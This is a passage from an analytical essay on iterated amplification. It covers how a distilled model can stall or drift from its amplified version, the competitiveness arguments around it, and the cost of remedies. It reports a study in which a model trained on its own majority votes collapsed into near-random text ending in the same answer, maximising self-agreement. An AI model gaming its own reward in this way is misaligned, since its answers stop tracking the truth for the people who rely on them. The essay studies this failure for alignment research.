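If the model gets a question wrong, it must disagree with its amplified version somewhere, as long as H's splitting always ends in questions that H can answer unaided. Somewhere in the tree there must be a question that the model gets wrong although it gets all the subquestions right. Otherwise every wrong answer would have another wrong answer below it, and the splitting would never end. On that question, H receives correct replies, so the amplified version gets it right. Here it might be the question of whether a delay on line 4 holds up line 7. H would go through the connections one by one and find that it does.

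Developers could find the disagreement by checking subquestions as well as users' questions. To check one answer completely, they would have to go through its whole tree, so they could do this only for a sample. With two subquestions per question, a six-level tree has 127 questions, which people could work through by hand a few dozen times. The results would separate the possibilities:

| | Gap between the model and its amplified version | Accuracy against trees worked through in full |
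|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | Opens at each new level, then closes | Rises |
| Stalling | Stays open one level beyond what the model can do | Stays the same |
| Drifting | Closes on typical questions | Stays the same or falls |

Majority voting amplifies a model by repeating a problem instead of splitting it, and training a model on its own majority vote can eventually make it collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and was rewarded for those that gave the most common answer. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on other competition problems as before training. On the largest training set, with over 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the model's agreement with its own majority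 rose sharply to the maximum, because it had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost whatever the problem was.

This model matched its amplified version perfectly. It also had enough layers to do better, since the same network kept improving when the researchers trained it on correct answers. A model can therefore drift well before it runs out of capacity. A model should find it harder to match its amplified version when H splits the question than when the answer is decided by a vote, because giving the same answer to every subquestion would rarely lead H to that answer. But a milder mistake, like the one about delays, could persist.

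Drift is most likely on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems. Once the vote picks a wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), training on consensus answers lowered voting accuracy in every run, by 10 to 27 percentage points on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. Where the majority had been wrong from the start, the model gave wrong answers more consistently after training.

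A small network may be more prone to this. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a compact model that got worse as it repeatedly trained on its own product labels. The paper suggests that limited capacity made the model's attempts too similar, so a vote among them reflected its biases. If that guess is right, a network that has run out of capacity during iterated amplification may make more mistakes while voting catches fewer of them.

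Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training early. Taking the labels from a fixed earlier model also helped. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), several newer methods filter out doubtful votes or intervene before a wrong answer becomes the majority, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers. Iterated amplification has the same weakness unless people keep supplying some answers that don't depend on the current model.

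### Whether a rival could do better

A defender can accept all this and reply that the distilled model only has to match what other developers can build, not HCH. If no 12-layer network can give a 20-level tree's answers in one forward pass, other developers' 12-layer networks can't either, however they train them.

This is close to Christiano's aim. In the exchange with Dai, he said that amplification should make fewer errors than a model trained by trial and error on results, and Dai has described the goal as a safe system at least 90% as efficient as unsafe competitors. Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI to do.

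The reply is correct about what a network can represent, since every theorem about fixed-depth transformers applies to the rival too. But the rival only has to be right about the task, while the distilled model also has to be right about every subtask that H's method passes through, using the same layers and weights.

In the molecule example, a rival trained on measurements could predict the property with eight of its 12 layers, while the distilled model could not get past the simulation. The reply works only if Christiano's restriction on subtasks holds, and the rival's depth doesn't guarantee that. The restriction held in the 2018 puzzles, where H's subquestions were mostly easier versions of the same puzzle, and the distilled network did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. It probably holds for much of the transit question too, since the cost of one tunnel is easier to estimate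 than that of a whole system.

The rival also needs results to train on, and nobody has 100,000 finished transit systems with a verdict on each. It might use riders' ratings instead, but its model would then be good at getting high ratings. On such tasks, a stalled model may be the better product even if it is far from the tree, as long as it hasn't drifted and still answers as people would want.

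Comparing networks of equal depth has a more practical problem. Leading models now write long chains of thought before they answer hard questions. A distilled model that answers in one pass would be competing with models that run the same layers thousands of times in a row, and so aren't bound by the limit on a single pass.

### What it costs to go further

Developers whose model has stalled could keep some levels of amplification when the model is in use. If the network can hold a six-level tree, splitting each user's question twice gives the answers of an eight-level tree. With three subquestions per question, this takes nine calls to the model and four splits by H′, the model that imitates H. Three extra levels would take 27 calls and 13 splits.

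This kind of extra computation is acceptable in Go programs, which search before each move, but it soon becomes a problem for an AI that competes on price. In another 2018 exchange, Christiano wrote that a method ten times slower than its rivals would almost certainly fail, and two extra levels make the model about ten times slower. Keeping levels also means that the finished model no longer answers in one step, as it was supposed to. The rounds still can't resume, because the network can't absorb the next level.

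Letting the model write out its reasoning is more flexible, since it can write a lot for a hard question and little for an easy one. Competing models already do this, so it needn't put the distilled model at a disadvantage. A chain of thought removes the limit on serial steps, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions in the tree. If the model had to write 20 tokens for each of the 88,573 questions in a ten-level tree, one answer would take about 1.8 million tokens. Once the network has no spare capacity and no better method, each new level makes such a text about three times as long, so every use of the model again requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of levels.

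Adding layers between rounds completely gives up the claim about fixed-size networks. It still fits the original idea, because Hubinger already assumes an infinitely large model when describing the limit. Developers can add layers that at first pass their input on unchanged, so the larger network starts with everything the smaller one learned. Each round then has untrained layers available, as in the proofs about learning parity and long chains from easier cases.

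For a tree whose subquestions can all go out at once, with three subquestions per question and two layers per level, two more levels would cost:

| Remedy | Cost of two more levels | Can people read the added steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping levels at use time | 9 model calls and 4 splits by H′ for every answer | Yes |
| Written reasoning | Text for up to 13 questions in every answer | Usually |
| More layers | About 4 layers, with room for up to 9 times as many subanswers | No |

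Adding layers is the fastest choice for a tree like this, at least while the network is wide enough. It saves much less time when the second of two subquestions has to wait for the first. Stacking two such levels on a full 12-layer network takes it to 26 layers and then to 54. Running the two levels at use time instead takes four consecutive runs of the 12-layer network, or 48 layers of work, plus the splitting. The answer takes about as long either way, but with the deeper network nobody can check the subanswers along the way.
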